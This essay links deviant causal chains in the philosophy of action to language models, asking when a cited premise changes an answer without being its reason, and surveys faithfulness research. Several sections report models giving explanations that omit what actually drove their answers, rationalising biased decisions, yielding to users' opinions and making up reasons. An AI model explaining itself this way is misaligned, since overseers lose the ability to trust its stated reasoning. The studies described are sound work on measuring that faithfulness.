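# Deviant causal chains in language models: when a cited premise changes an answer without being its reason

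## How can a premise change a model's answer without being its reason?

In a deviant causal chain, a reason causes the result it supports, but the result is not something done for that reason. The term comes from the philosophy of action, which studies what people do intentionally and why. In the best-known example, a mountaineer wants to be rid of the partner hanging from his rope. The thought of letting go upsets him so much that his grip fails, and the partner falls. He had a reason to let go, and it caused him to let go, but he did not let go for that reason.

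Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, raise a similar problem. Suppose a user gives a model some facts and a question, and the model cites one of the facts in its answer. Even if the answer would have been different without that fact, the fact may not have been the model's reason. The sentence stating it can alter the output through its wording or its place in the text as well as through its meaning, and even its meaning can have effects that have little to do with the question.

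### Normative and motivating reasons

A consideration is anything stated that could count for or against an action or an answer. Philosophers call a consideration a normative reason when it does count in favour of an action, and someone's motivating reason when it is the consideration for which they acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a British finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and may also be the minister's motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in child obesity would still be a normative reason for the tax, but it would not be her motivating reason.

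Normative reasons can conflict. If a joke is funny but will embarrass someone, there is a reason to tell it and a reason not to. What a person ought to do depends on how such reasons weigh against each other, so a consideration can be a reason even when others outweigh it.

A motivating reason need not be a good reason or even a fact. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful, though she has not. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, but his belief in it is what explains the murder. Many philosophers therefore recognise explanatory reasons as a separate category. An explanatory reason accounts for an action whether or not the agent acted in light of it. The mountaineer's wish to be rid of his partner is an explanatory reason for the fall.

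People can also see two reasons for doing something and act on only one. Someone who hoovers early in the morning may know that they will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Comparing the merits of the two reasons will not settle which one the person acted on.

### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

The American philosopher Donald Davidson built a theory of action on cases of that kind. When he published it in 1963, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes, as *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts. On their view, even a man's decision to propose did not count as a cause of his kneeling. One of their arguments, which A. I. Melden pressed, was that causes and effects must be logically independent of each other, whereas a reason and its action are not. For example, a driver who raises an arm is intentionally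 signalling a turn only if he means to signal. Davidson replied that the logical connection is between two descriptions, and that the events they describe are still distinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* uses sunburn as an example. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but exposure to the sun and the burn are still two things.

Davidson set out his own account in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which he reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He argued that whenever people act for a reason, they have a favourable attitude, such as a desire or a sense of duty, towards actions of some kind, and they believe that their action is of that kind. He called this pair the primary reason. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler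 outside. On Davidson's view, flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are one action under two descriptions, and the primary reason makes sense of it only under the first. So the man flipped the switch intentionally but alerted the prowler unintentionally.

For Davidson, reasons are states of mind. Most philosophers today take a motivating reason to be the consideration an agent believes, rather than the belief itself. Davidson's central argument still works with this newer usage, because an agent has to believe a consideration, or stand in some similar relation to it, to act on it.

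A person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, but not for that reason. In the encyclopedia's example, Larry goes to Gus the Barber. He wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus has some. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip. Suppose he went for the haircut. According to Davidson, this is true because the desire for a haircut, together with the matching belief, caused Larry to go, and the desire for cream soda did not. How well each desire makes sense of the trip can't settle this, because both do so equally well. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes has to explain the difference another way, a demand that became known as Davidson's Challenge.

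Some of his opponents have tried to meet it with claims about what would have happened otherwise. For example, Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would have left it had it been unhealthy, but would have eaten it even if it had been bland, then health was her reason and flavour was not. The two considerations differ in counterfactual dependence, because whether she ate the asparagus depended on its being healthy but not on its being delicious.

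Davidson's 1963 paper gives only necessary conditions for acting for a reason, as Speaks (2004) points out in the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. Anyone who acts for a reason has a belief and an attitude that cause the action. It does not follow that whenever a belief and an attitude cause an action they would justify, the person acted for that reason. In a footnote to the 1963 paper, Davidson hoped for a full set of sufficient conditions, but ten years later he had given up on finding one.

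### The climber and the wild pigs

He explained why in "Freedom to Act" (1973), with a story he credited to Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone he wants to kill. He misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman wanted this death, and his wanting it led him to fire the shot that caused it. Yet few people would say he killed the victim intentionally.

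Davidson found a natural repair in the work of David Armstrong. Perhaps the chain of events has to follow, at least roughly, the course of the agent's own practical reasoning. The gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun, that the bullet would enter the victim's body and that the wound would kill him. His reasoning did not involve the pigs. Davidson was not sure whether a repair of this sort could work in the end, but he was sure that it did not solve the climber case.

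A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. Davidson wrote that this belief and want "might so unnerve him as to cause him to loosen his ...", although he never chose to loosen it and did not do so intentionally. The case meets all of Davidson's 1963 conditions, since the climber has the attitude and the belief, and together they cause the movement that they would have justified. Adding a middle step, in which the belief and the want first make him want to loosen his hold, does not help, because one can still ask how the new want came about and how it acted on his hands. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, adds that the same problem arises for intentions, since the climber's nerve could fail just after he had formed the intention to let go.

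These cases differ in where the causal chain goes astray. In basic deviance, it goes astray between the agent's mental states and the bodily movement, as with the climber. In consequential deviance, the agent has already acted, and the chain goes astray between that action and its further effects, as with the pigs. Davidson called these internal and external chains. Others speak of basic and non-basic deviance, primary and secondary deviance, or antecedential and consequential waywardness, though these pairs of terms do not line up perfectly.

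The gunman did not kill his victim intentionally, but, as Keil observes, what he did was intentional under another description: he intentionally shot at the victim, or at least intentionally pulled the trigger. The climber lost his grip out of nervousness, which is not intentional under any description, so he performed no action at all.

A case of Ralf Stoecker's, which Keil reports, counts against explaining the difference by whether the causal chain deviates inside or outside the body. A would-be doctor tries to cure his own nausea by injecting himself with a substance that is in fact useless. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, which relieves the nausea. The chain deviates inside his body, yet he belongs with the gunman because he did inject himself on purpose.

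Both cases pass a test of counterfactual dependence. Bernstein notes in *Deviant Causation and the Law* that courts establish causation by asking whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's conduct, and that deviant chains pass this test. In one of her examples, an assassin shoots at a victim and misses, but the noise wakes a second assassin, sent by a different agency, who shoots and kills the victim. If the first assassin had not fired, the victim would have lived. The climber's case passes too, because he would have kept hold of the rope without his belief and his want. The test can therefore distinguish Larry's haircut from his cream soda, but not letting go on purpose from letting go out of nerves.

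Davidson despaired of spelling out how a reason must cause an action to be the reason the agent acted on. This was partly because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* explains, he thought that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. Later philosophers have proposed conditions beyond causation, but none has won general agreement.

### How a language model produces an answer

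*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model splits the prompt, the text the user supplies, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers of a neural network. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the list at every position with information from earlier positions, so the numbers at a supplier's name can come to reflect an earlier sentence about that supplier. The network then assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the book's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". The program samples one token, drawing it at random according to these probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw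 is random, the same prompt can lead to different answers. Training sets the weights, the numbers that govern these calculations, and they stay fixed while the model answers, so a prompt can influence the answer only as input to the computation. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the final answer. Its tokens become part of the text, so the answer depends on them as well as on the prompt.

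### The supplier example

This procedure has no separate channel for premises. A sentence in a prompt adds certain words, occupies certain positions, and has a meaning that the network may represent more or less well. Any of these can shift the probabilities.

Take an invented case. A clinic buys vials of an injectable drug from supplier A. Supplier B is cheaper, and the clinic asks a language model whether to stay with A or move to B. Among the facts in the prompt is the sentence that a recent audit found contamination in B's vials. The model recommends A and cites the audit. When the clinic removes that one sentence and asks again, the model usually recommends B. (Exact frequencies matter for testing such a case but not for stating the puzzle.)

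The audit's finding is a normative reason to stay with A, because contaminated injections can harm the patients the clinic is there to treat. B's lower price is a normative reason to switch to B, though presumably a weaker one. The recommendation also counterfactually depends on the sentence about the audit. All of this would also be true if a pharmacist read the audit and sensibly stayed with A. At least four routes through the network would fit these facts.

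One of them runs through the audit's bearing, or how the premise supports the answer given the question and the goal. Contamination makes B's vials unsafe, the clinic needs safe vials, and a lower price does not make up for the danger, so A is the better choice. If the sentence changes the answer because the network's computation follows these connections, the premise influences the answer because of its bearing on that answer, which is called uptake. The pharmacist's decision works the same way.

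The word "contamination" could produce the same recommendation without any of those connections. In ordinary writing, it often appears near illness, product recalls and lawsuits, and a network that learns by predicting text will absorb such associations whether or not they fit a given case. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model that repeatedly encounters sentences in which a professor is "he" may come to associate professors with male pronouns only. A model could likewise have learned to make a recommendation less probable for any name that appears near "contamination", as B does in this prompt. The association would have the same effect if the auditors had cleared B of contamination, since the word would still appear near B's name.

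Or the sentence might matter only because of its position. Suppose the prompt gives B's price, then the audit, then the question, and the model is strongly influenced by whatever comes right before a question. When the clinic removes the sentence about the audit, the price comes right before the question and the model recommends B, the cheap supplier. When the sentence is in place, the price is further back and has less influence, so the model recommends A because of its years of service to the clinic. A sentence of the same length about the colour of B's delivery vans would have had the same effect.

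The last of the four does involve the content of the sentence. The network processes it as news that a medical product is contaminated, and this brings on a state of general caution. Caution here means any internal condition, felt or not, that makes warnings, hedges and conservative advice generally more likely. This condition also favours the existing arrangement, so the model recommends A, the current supplier. It makes no difference that the contaminated vials are B's. If the clinic had already been buying from B, the same caution would have favoured B.

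Whichever route is at work, the model can then write that it recommends A because an audit found contamination in B's vials. That explanation is more predicted text, and contamination is an obvious thing to cite when recommending the other supplier. The routes can also operate together, just as a person can hoover early for two reasons at once. None of them requires a malfunction. Keil compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in being unwanted. Similarly, nothing in a neural network's arithmetic separates deviant chains from normal ones.

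Only the caution route closely matches Davidson's climber. The climber loses his nerve because he understands that loosening his hold would send the other man down the mountain. The thought has its effect through its content, but that effect is a fit of nerves where there should have been a decision. The caution likewise depends on the content of the sentence about the audit, since a report that B's vials were spotless would not have caused it. It leads to a general lean towards the status quo rather than a judgement about B.

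The word and position routes bypass the premise's content. In a comparable human case, a climber's companion shouts an excellent reason for letting go of the rope, and the climber lets go because the shout startles him. He need not have understood a word of it. Davidson's 1963 conditions exclude this case because no belief about the rope caused the climber to let go. The word and position routes are harder to exclude in the supplier example, because the clinic sees only the sentence that goes in and the recommendation that comes out. It cannot directly observe whether anything like a belief about B's vials led from one to the other.

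The word, position and caution routes all resemble basic deviance more than consequential deviance, because the causal chain deviates before the model gives an answer. In a counterpart to the wild pigs case, it would deviate afterwards. The model might recommend A because of the audit's bearing on the choice, a clerk might lose the recommendation, and the clinic might then stay with A only because nobody sent in the form for the change. The parallel with basic deviance is inexact, because a climber who loses his grip has visibly lost control, while a model on the caution route still produces a complete and sensible recommendation with a citation.

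A case is deviant in this way when the premise supports the answer and the answer depends on the premise, but the premise is not the reason for the answer. If the premise doesn't support the answer, it is only a bad influence, as when a model prefers A because the prompt mentions A's handsome logo. If the answer doesn't depend on the audit, the audit is like Larry's cream soda, a good reason that had no part in what happened, even if the model cites it. If the premise is the reason, the case is an ordinary one, like the pharmacist's. The clinic can check for support by reading the prompt, and for dependence by deleting the audit sentence and asking again. Neither check shows whether the audit was the reason, because the recommendation would pass both on any of the four routes.

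## Why does deleting the premise not settle the matter?

Researchers who test the reasons that language models give do much what the clinic did. They change something in a prompt, run the model again and compare any change in the answer with the model's explanation. They call an explanation faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) defines the simplest version, the deletion test, which cuts out a stretch of the prompt that may have influenced the model and checks whether the response changes. Other tests insert or swap words, but they also assume that a consideration mattered if changing it changes the answer.

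### How researchers test stated reasons

In an early test, *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) inserted words instead of deleting them. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions and explain their answers, then used a separate program to look for insertions that would change an answer. An explanation counted as unfaithful if it left out the inserted words. In one task, the model decided whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it or did neither. One model had judged that "A tall person in a suit" neither followed from nor contradicted a description of a man in a black suit. When "blue" was inserted before "suit", the model sensibly switched to "contradiction", but explained that a man is not a tall person. On the three datasets, the worst-scoring models gave unfaithful explanations for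 37%, 52% and 59% of the test items.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, edited whole concepts. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compares two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 runs, it preferred the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, character and skills but never gender. When the experimenters swapped only the applicants' genders, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time and still never cited gender.

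To do this systematically, they had another language model list the concepts in each question, such as the applicants' ages, and rewrite the question with one concept removed or replaced. They collected 50 answers to each version. If x is the original question and x′ an edited one, the causal effect of the edited concept is the average, over all its edited versions, of

D( P(Y | x′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

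Here P(Y | x) is the distribution of the model's answers to x, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. Matton and colleagues compared this effect with how often the model's explanations cited the concept as an influence. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across the concepts in a question, so a model scores well if it often cites the concepts with large effects and rarely cites the others.

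On 30 questions from a test of social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, all three scored between 0.30 and 0.50. With so few questions, the margins of error are wide and the ranking of the models means little. Single cases are more informative. In one medical question, a young woman has collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental status on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other concept, with an effect of 0.32, yet Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

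In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent ran such experiments largely by itself. It searched real conversations for surprising behaviour, then tried 5 to 15 edits to each prompt. In one conversation, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but "max" was not the largest number the code could return. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

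### Ordinary unfaithfulness

In the nursing example, the explanations omit the gender that drove the choice and cite considerations that had much less influence. In the pure form of ordinary unfaithfulness, an unmentioned cue determines the answer and the cited premise has no effect on it.

Turpin and colleagues made this failure widely known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they planted cues in prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured or a pattern in the position of the right option. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. Another of their tasks, which Matton and colleagues adapted, uses questions that invite a stereotyped answer and also contain weak evidence about each person. A model can then cite that evidence for a choice that the stereotype produced.

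In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested newer models with planted hints. According to Young, they added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor favoured it or that a leaked answer key listed it. If the model switched to that option, the hint counted as having influenced it. Text hints influenced answers 10,276 times. Individual models acknowledged these hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, but such rates depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 reached 75% here, perhaps because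 Young worded the hints more explicitly and counted more kinds of remark as an acknowledgement. A second way of classifying the same responses raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%.

An ordinary detail can change an answer just as a planted hint can. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) varied one sentence about the applicant's religion in 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the sentence changed the decision, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the stated reason for rejecting one was the debt-to-income ratio, and the stated reason for approving the other was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed that same ratio. The ratio was relevant to both decisions, but it cannot explain why they differed.

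Explanations can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked other models to predict how 18 language models would answer slightly changed questions. Seeing a model's explanation of its original answer eliminated between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors, although 5% to 15% of explanations misled every predictor. Training can also make explanations more informative. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for acknowledging a cue when it had changed their answer, and for not claiming its influence when it hadn't. This improved detection of a cue's influence from the chain of thought by about 35 points out of 100. Hase and Potts took no position on which cues are good evidence, so a trained model may defer to the supposed professor as much as before, as long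 as its reasoning shows that it does.

### Deviant citation

Even if such training worked perfectly, and models cited exactly those premises that changed their answers, the puzzle about the supplier would remain. The model's citation of the audit would pass as faithful whichever of the four routes led from the audit to the answer. In a deviant case, unlike in ordinary unfaithfulness, the cited premise does change the answer, but it does so in the wrong way.

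The hint about the professor could produce such a case. An expert's opinion is some evidence for an answer, though in Young's experiment it was misleading. Suppose a model switches to option B and cites the professor. It may have given weight to expert testimony. Or the letter B may have become more probable merely because it had just appeared in the prompt, as it might have if the prompt had mentioned vitamin B. Young's judges assessed whether the written reasoning relied on the hint or only mentioned it, but a model can write reasoning that relies on the professor even if the letter alone produced the switch.

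Matton and colleagues' measure also doesn't capture the direction of an effect. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so a sentence about contamination would count as influential even if it made the model more likely to recommend the contaminated supplier. One of their questions asks which of two volunteers at a bake sale is incompetent. What each man was doing had a fairly large effect on GPT-3.5's answers (0.37), and the model's explanations always cited what the men were doing. This match between effect and explanation raises the model's score, whether or not the model treated asking for help with measurements as a sign of incompetence.

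Atanasova and colleagues recognised part of this problem, noting that an inserted word might shift a model's focus to other parts of the input, so that the new answer was not based on the word itself. They thought an explanation should still mention the word, because inserting it changed the answer. That is reasonable if the aim is to find what triggers an answer, but the trigger may not be the model's reason for giving it. They also supposed that such cases were rare, especially with insertions, and left the matter to later research. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which deletes objects from pictures, likewise presents its measures as probes of behaviour, not proof of the model's internal reasoning.

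Deleting the premise doesn't settle the matter partly because any edit changes several things at once. Deleting the audit sentence removes a claim and an alarming word, shortens the prompt and may leave the price next to the question. Swaps are often cleaner, but *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that changing which option a cue names also changes whether the cue agrees with the answer the model is explaining. A single deletion can't separate these changes, though well-chosen edits can separate some of them.

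The deletion test can also miss a reason the model used. Suppose the clinic's prompt had mentioned a recall of B's vials as well as the audit. Either alone might be enough for the model to recommend A, so deleting the audit would not change the recommendation, even if the model had relied on both. This is why *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) accepts that an answer about a picture may rightly stay the same when one of the cues it cites is edited.

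### Splitting an effect between routes

A natural next step is to measure the routes separately. Let A stand for the model's recommending supplier A. Let S be 1 if the prompt contains the audit sentence and 0 if it does not, and let C be the content that the network represents, here that an audit found contamination in B's vials. The notation do(S=1) means that an experimenter puts the sentence in, as opposed to finding prompts that already contain it. The total effect of the sentence is

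P(A | do(S=1)) − P(A | do(S=0))

The clinic can estimate this by running both prompts many times. One run of each is not enough, because the model samples its answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes this point about faithfulness tests in general.

Sampling also makes it unclear what it means to say that a particular recommendation would have been different. Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, compares two interpretations. Under the first, we run the model on the changed prompt and see how often it gives each answer. Under the second, we hold fixed the random draw that produced the original answer. Beckers shows that the second can imply that a given answer would certainly have changed in one model and certainly not in another, even when the two models behave identically. Beckers prefers the first interpretation, which the formula above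 also uses.

To isolate one route, Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, imagines a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To find the effect that runs through the aspirin, we would withhold the drug but give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. The corresponding effect through content is

P(A | do(S=0), C set as under S=1) − P(A | do(S=0))

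One experiment leaves the sentence stating the premise out of the prompt but sets the network's representation of its content to what it would have been with the sentence in. This gives the effect of the content alone. The reverse experiment keeps the sentence in but sets the content as if it were absent, which gives the effect of everything else about the sentence, such as its wording and position. Both are path-specific effects, meaning the part of an effect that travels along a chosen route. Editing the prompt cannot produce either situation exactly, because the words carry the content. An experimenter would have to find where the network represents the content and intervene there.

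The table gives invented figures for four models. Each recommends A 20% of the time without the audit sentence and 90% of the time with it, so the total effect is always 70 percentage points.

| How the sentence works | Recommends A with content alone | Recommends A with everything else alone | Effect through content | Effect through everything else | Sum of the two effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
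| Mostly through content | 85% | 25% | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Mostly through wording or position | 25% | 85% | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Only through both together | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Through either one | 80% | 70% | 60 | 50 | 110 |

A deletion test would give the same result for all four. In the last two rows, the separate effects do not add up to the total, because the routes interact. For example, a network might use what it represents about B only when a sentence about B comes right before the question. Content and position would then have no effect separately but a large one together. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) describes a natural case of this in clownfish. All clownfish are born male, and one male in a group becomes female. The group of males thus produces the female, but offspring require both. In the last row, either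 route is nearly enough by itself, so adding the two effects counts much of the influence twice.

It is possible to make the parts add up by assigning the interaction to one of the routes. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) sets out two ways of doing so. In one, we measure the effect of content with the sentence absent, as above. In the other, we measure it with the sentence present:

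P(A | do(S=1)) − P(A | do(S=1), C set as under S=0)

For the model that needs both routes together, the effect of content is 0 points by the first method and 70 by the second. So when routes interact, there is no single answer to how much of the effect ran through content.

### Deviance within the content route

If an experimenter did all this and found that content accounted for the full 70 points, with no interaction, that would rule out the word and position routes but not the caution route, which depends on content, as the climber's loss of nerve does. The climber's grip would fail even if someone put the thought into his head by other means.

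The experimenter could divide the content route again, for example into one branch that leads from the news of contamination through a judgement about B's vials to the recommendation, and another that leads through general caution. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) gives formulas for the effect along any chosen set of paths, with the remainder assigned to all the other paths. But the experimenter has to choose the set, because the formulas measure how much of an effect travels along a path, not whether that path makes the premise a reason.

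The experimenter also can't choose the bundle just by looking at which states a path passes through. A pharmacist who reads the audit may feel alarmed, and the alarm may make her check the details and think harder about patients' safety. Her decision can still rest on the audit, even though alarm helped cause it. Conversely, a model might first represent B's vials as unsafe, and this could set off a general caution that favours the current supplier, whoever that is. The path would then include something like the right judgement, but that judgement would affect the answer without being the reason for it.

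## What other routes from premise to answer have been found in language models?

Experiments have shown that a model's answer can change with the wording of a prompt, the order of its parts, the user's opinion and internal states that resemble emotions. In a full deviant case, the model would cite a premise that supports its answer, but the premise would change the answer through one of these influences rather than as a reason. The experiments so far have not shown a full case, though a few come close.

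This is partly because of how the experiments work. An answer that the premise supports doesn't look wrong, so experimenters usually expose a route with a prompt in which it leads to one answer and the evidence supports another. A model that follows the route then gives an answer the premise doesn't support, which makes the premise only a bad influence. But the model probably also follows the route to some right answers, and those would be the deviant cases.

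### Words and sentence patterns

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen used this method in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) to study models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training examples, a second sentence built from the words of the first usually did follow from it, so a model could do well just by checking for shared words. They wrote pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", though the second sentence uses only words from the first. Models that did well on ordinary test items, including BERT, a leading model at the time, mostly got such pairs wrong. Presumably some of their right answers on the ordinary items had also come from checking for shared words.

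Jiang, Xie and colleagues ran a similar test on chatbots in *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024). One of their puzzles was the Linda problem, in which many people judge that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The puzzle is so famous that a model could learn to connect the name "Linda" with the right answer. Replacing the name could make models fail, although the name has no bearing on the logic.

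Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, turns the idea behind such tests into a condition. Let x be a prompt and t(x) a rewording that preserves its logic. Then

V( P(· | x), P(· | t(x)) ) ≤ ε

Here P(· | x) gives the probabilities of the model's possible next tokens, V measures the distance between two such distributions, and ε is a small number. Højer argues that training a model to predict text does not enforce this condition, so a model meets it only as far as regularities in the training text produce it. A model that breaks the condition is responding to something besides the logic, but a model that meets it could still reach its answer by the caution route, because an alarming report is still alarming when reworded.

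The grammar of a sentence can also affect a model's answer. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained open OLMo-2 models on 21,606 short statements linking two things, such as a place and its country or a film and its genre. Each kind of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, then completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern. When the experimenters put the same facts into a pattern from another subject area, accuracy fell to 40%, though the sentences still expressed the same link. When they kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, accuracy was still 93%.

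The result with opposites has a reasonable explanation, since anyone asked "Where is Paris undefined?", one of the researchers' examples, might take the question to be garbled and answer "France". The drop from 94% to 40% is harder to justify, but the researchers had built the link between pattern and subject into the training themselves. They also tested models without this special training, and the results were mixed. When they moved a task about the sentiment of tweets into a foreign pattern, the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 fell from 85% to 48%. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-4-Maverick fell only from 84% to 81%. These results show that the route exists, but they don't show a deviant case, because the models were completing facts and classifying sentences rather than citing premises.

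Irrelevant sentences can weaken the influence of relevant ones. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models short stories in which either of two independent causes can produce an effect. If the effect has occurred and we learn that one cause is present, the other becomes less likely, because we no longer need it to explain the effect. Psychologists call this explaining away. When the experimenters added irrelevant text, such as a remark about bank interest rates in a story about meaningless variables, many models showed less explaining away, though reasoning step by step largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same judgements in every condition. The added sentences supported no answer, so where they changed a model's judgements, they only interfered with its use of the relevant premises.

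### Order and question form

Reordering an argument's premises doesn't change its logic, so if the answer changes, the cause must be their position. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), Chen, Chi and colleagues found that shuffling premises could lower a model's accuracy by more than 30%. Models did best when the premises came in the order a proof would use them. This makes the position route in the supplier example plausible.

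The order of the options can also change a model's answer, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) showed for multiple-choice questions in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) reports a similar bias in models that act as judges. When ChatGPT compared its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, the experimenters could make Vicuna win on 66 of 80 questions just by changing which answer came first. A judge can always cite some real merit in the winning answer. But if position decided the verdict, that merit had no effect on it, and this is a case of ordinary unfaithfulness. The models in these experiments are several generations old.

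Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, studied how the form of a question affects the answer, using prompts with no planted hints. They asked models to compare two things and then reversed the question, so that the right answer was yes in one version and no in the other. In their main example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning in one of them that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 runs, this time reasoning that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

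The full experiment had 4,834 such pairs, with ten answers to each question from each of 15 models. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy differed between the two versions by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or towards no across similar questions, and its errors went the same way as this lean. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Models that reason at length thus seem to do this rarely, although some newer models did worse than their predecessors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when it had a much larger reasoning budget. It then answered some questions that it had previously declined for lack of information, and made up reasons for its answers.

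Perhaps the wording of a question affects which facts a model recalls, and those facts determine the answer. In the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs would fit this explanation, because only the facts changed. For example, a model might give a film different release dates in its two answers. But in about 18% of the pairs, the model used the same facts and changed its argument, which recall can't explain. Traces of the lean also appeared in models' internal states before the reasoning began.

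The river question meets nearly every condition for a deviant case. The answer is right, and the reasoning cites a fact about hemispheres that supports it. But there is no evidence that this fact changed the answer. If the model was so biased towards no that it would have said no anyway, the fact had no effect, like Larry's wish for cream soda. The experimenters reversed the question without changing the facts, so their results can't show whether the fact about hemispheres made a difference.

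### A user's opinion

When a user writes "I believe the answer is B", the opinion can move a model to B as evidence, if the user is likely to know, or as pressure to avoid contradicting the user. In both cases the answer depends on the opinion. If the user is well informed, the opinion also supports the answer in both cases, and "because you said so" would be a true report of what changed it. This makes opinions a harder case than shared words or sentence patterns, which are never good reasons for an answer.

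Probability theory says how much weight testimony deserves. Suppose a question has four options, and the user picks the right one with probability r and otherwise picks one of the wrong ones at random. Hearing the user say B should then multiply the odds of B against any other option by

3r / (1 − r)

For a user who is guessing, r is 0.25 and the factor is 1, so the opinion should change nothing. For a user who is right 90% of the time, the factor is 27. A model should therefore respond more to reliable users than to unreliable ones if it treats their opinions as testimony, but not necessarily if it is giving in to pressure.

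Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that claims of expertise had almost no effect on seven small open models. They put a user's opinion before each exam question, always in favour of a randomly chosen wrong option. On average, the models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time. Some of this agreement would have occurred without the opinion, since a model that gets a question wrong will sometimes choose the same option. Each model's agreement rate varied by at most 4.4% depending on whether users introduced themselves as beginners or experts, and in Llama 3.1 8B the internal states for different levels of claimed expertise largely overlapped. Grammatical person had a larger effect, with the models agreeing more often with "I believe" than with "they believe", by 13.6% on average.

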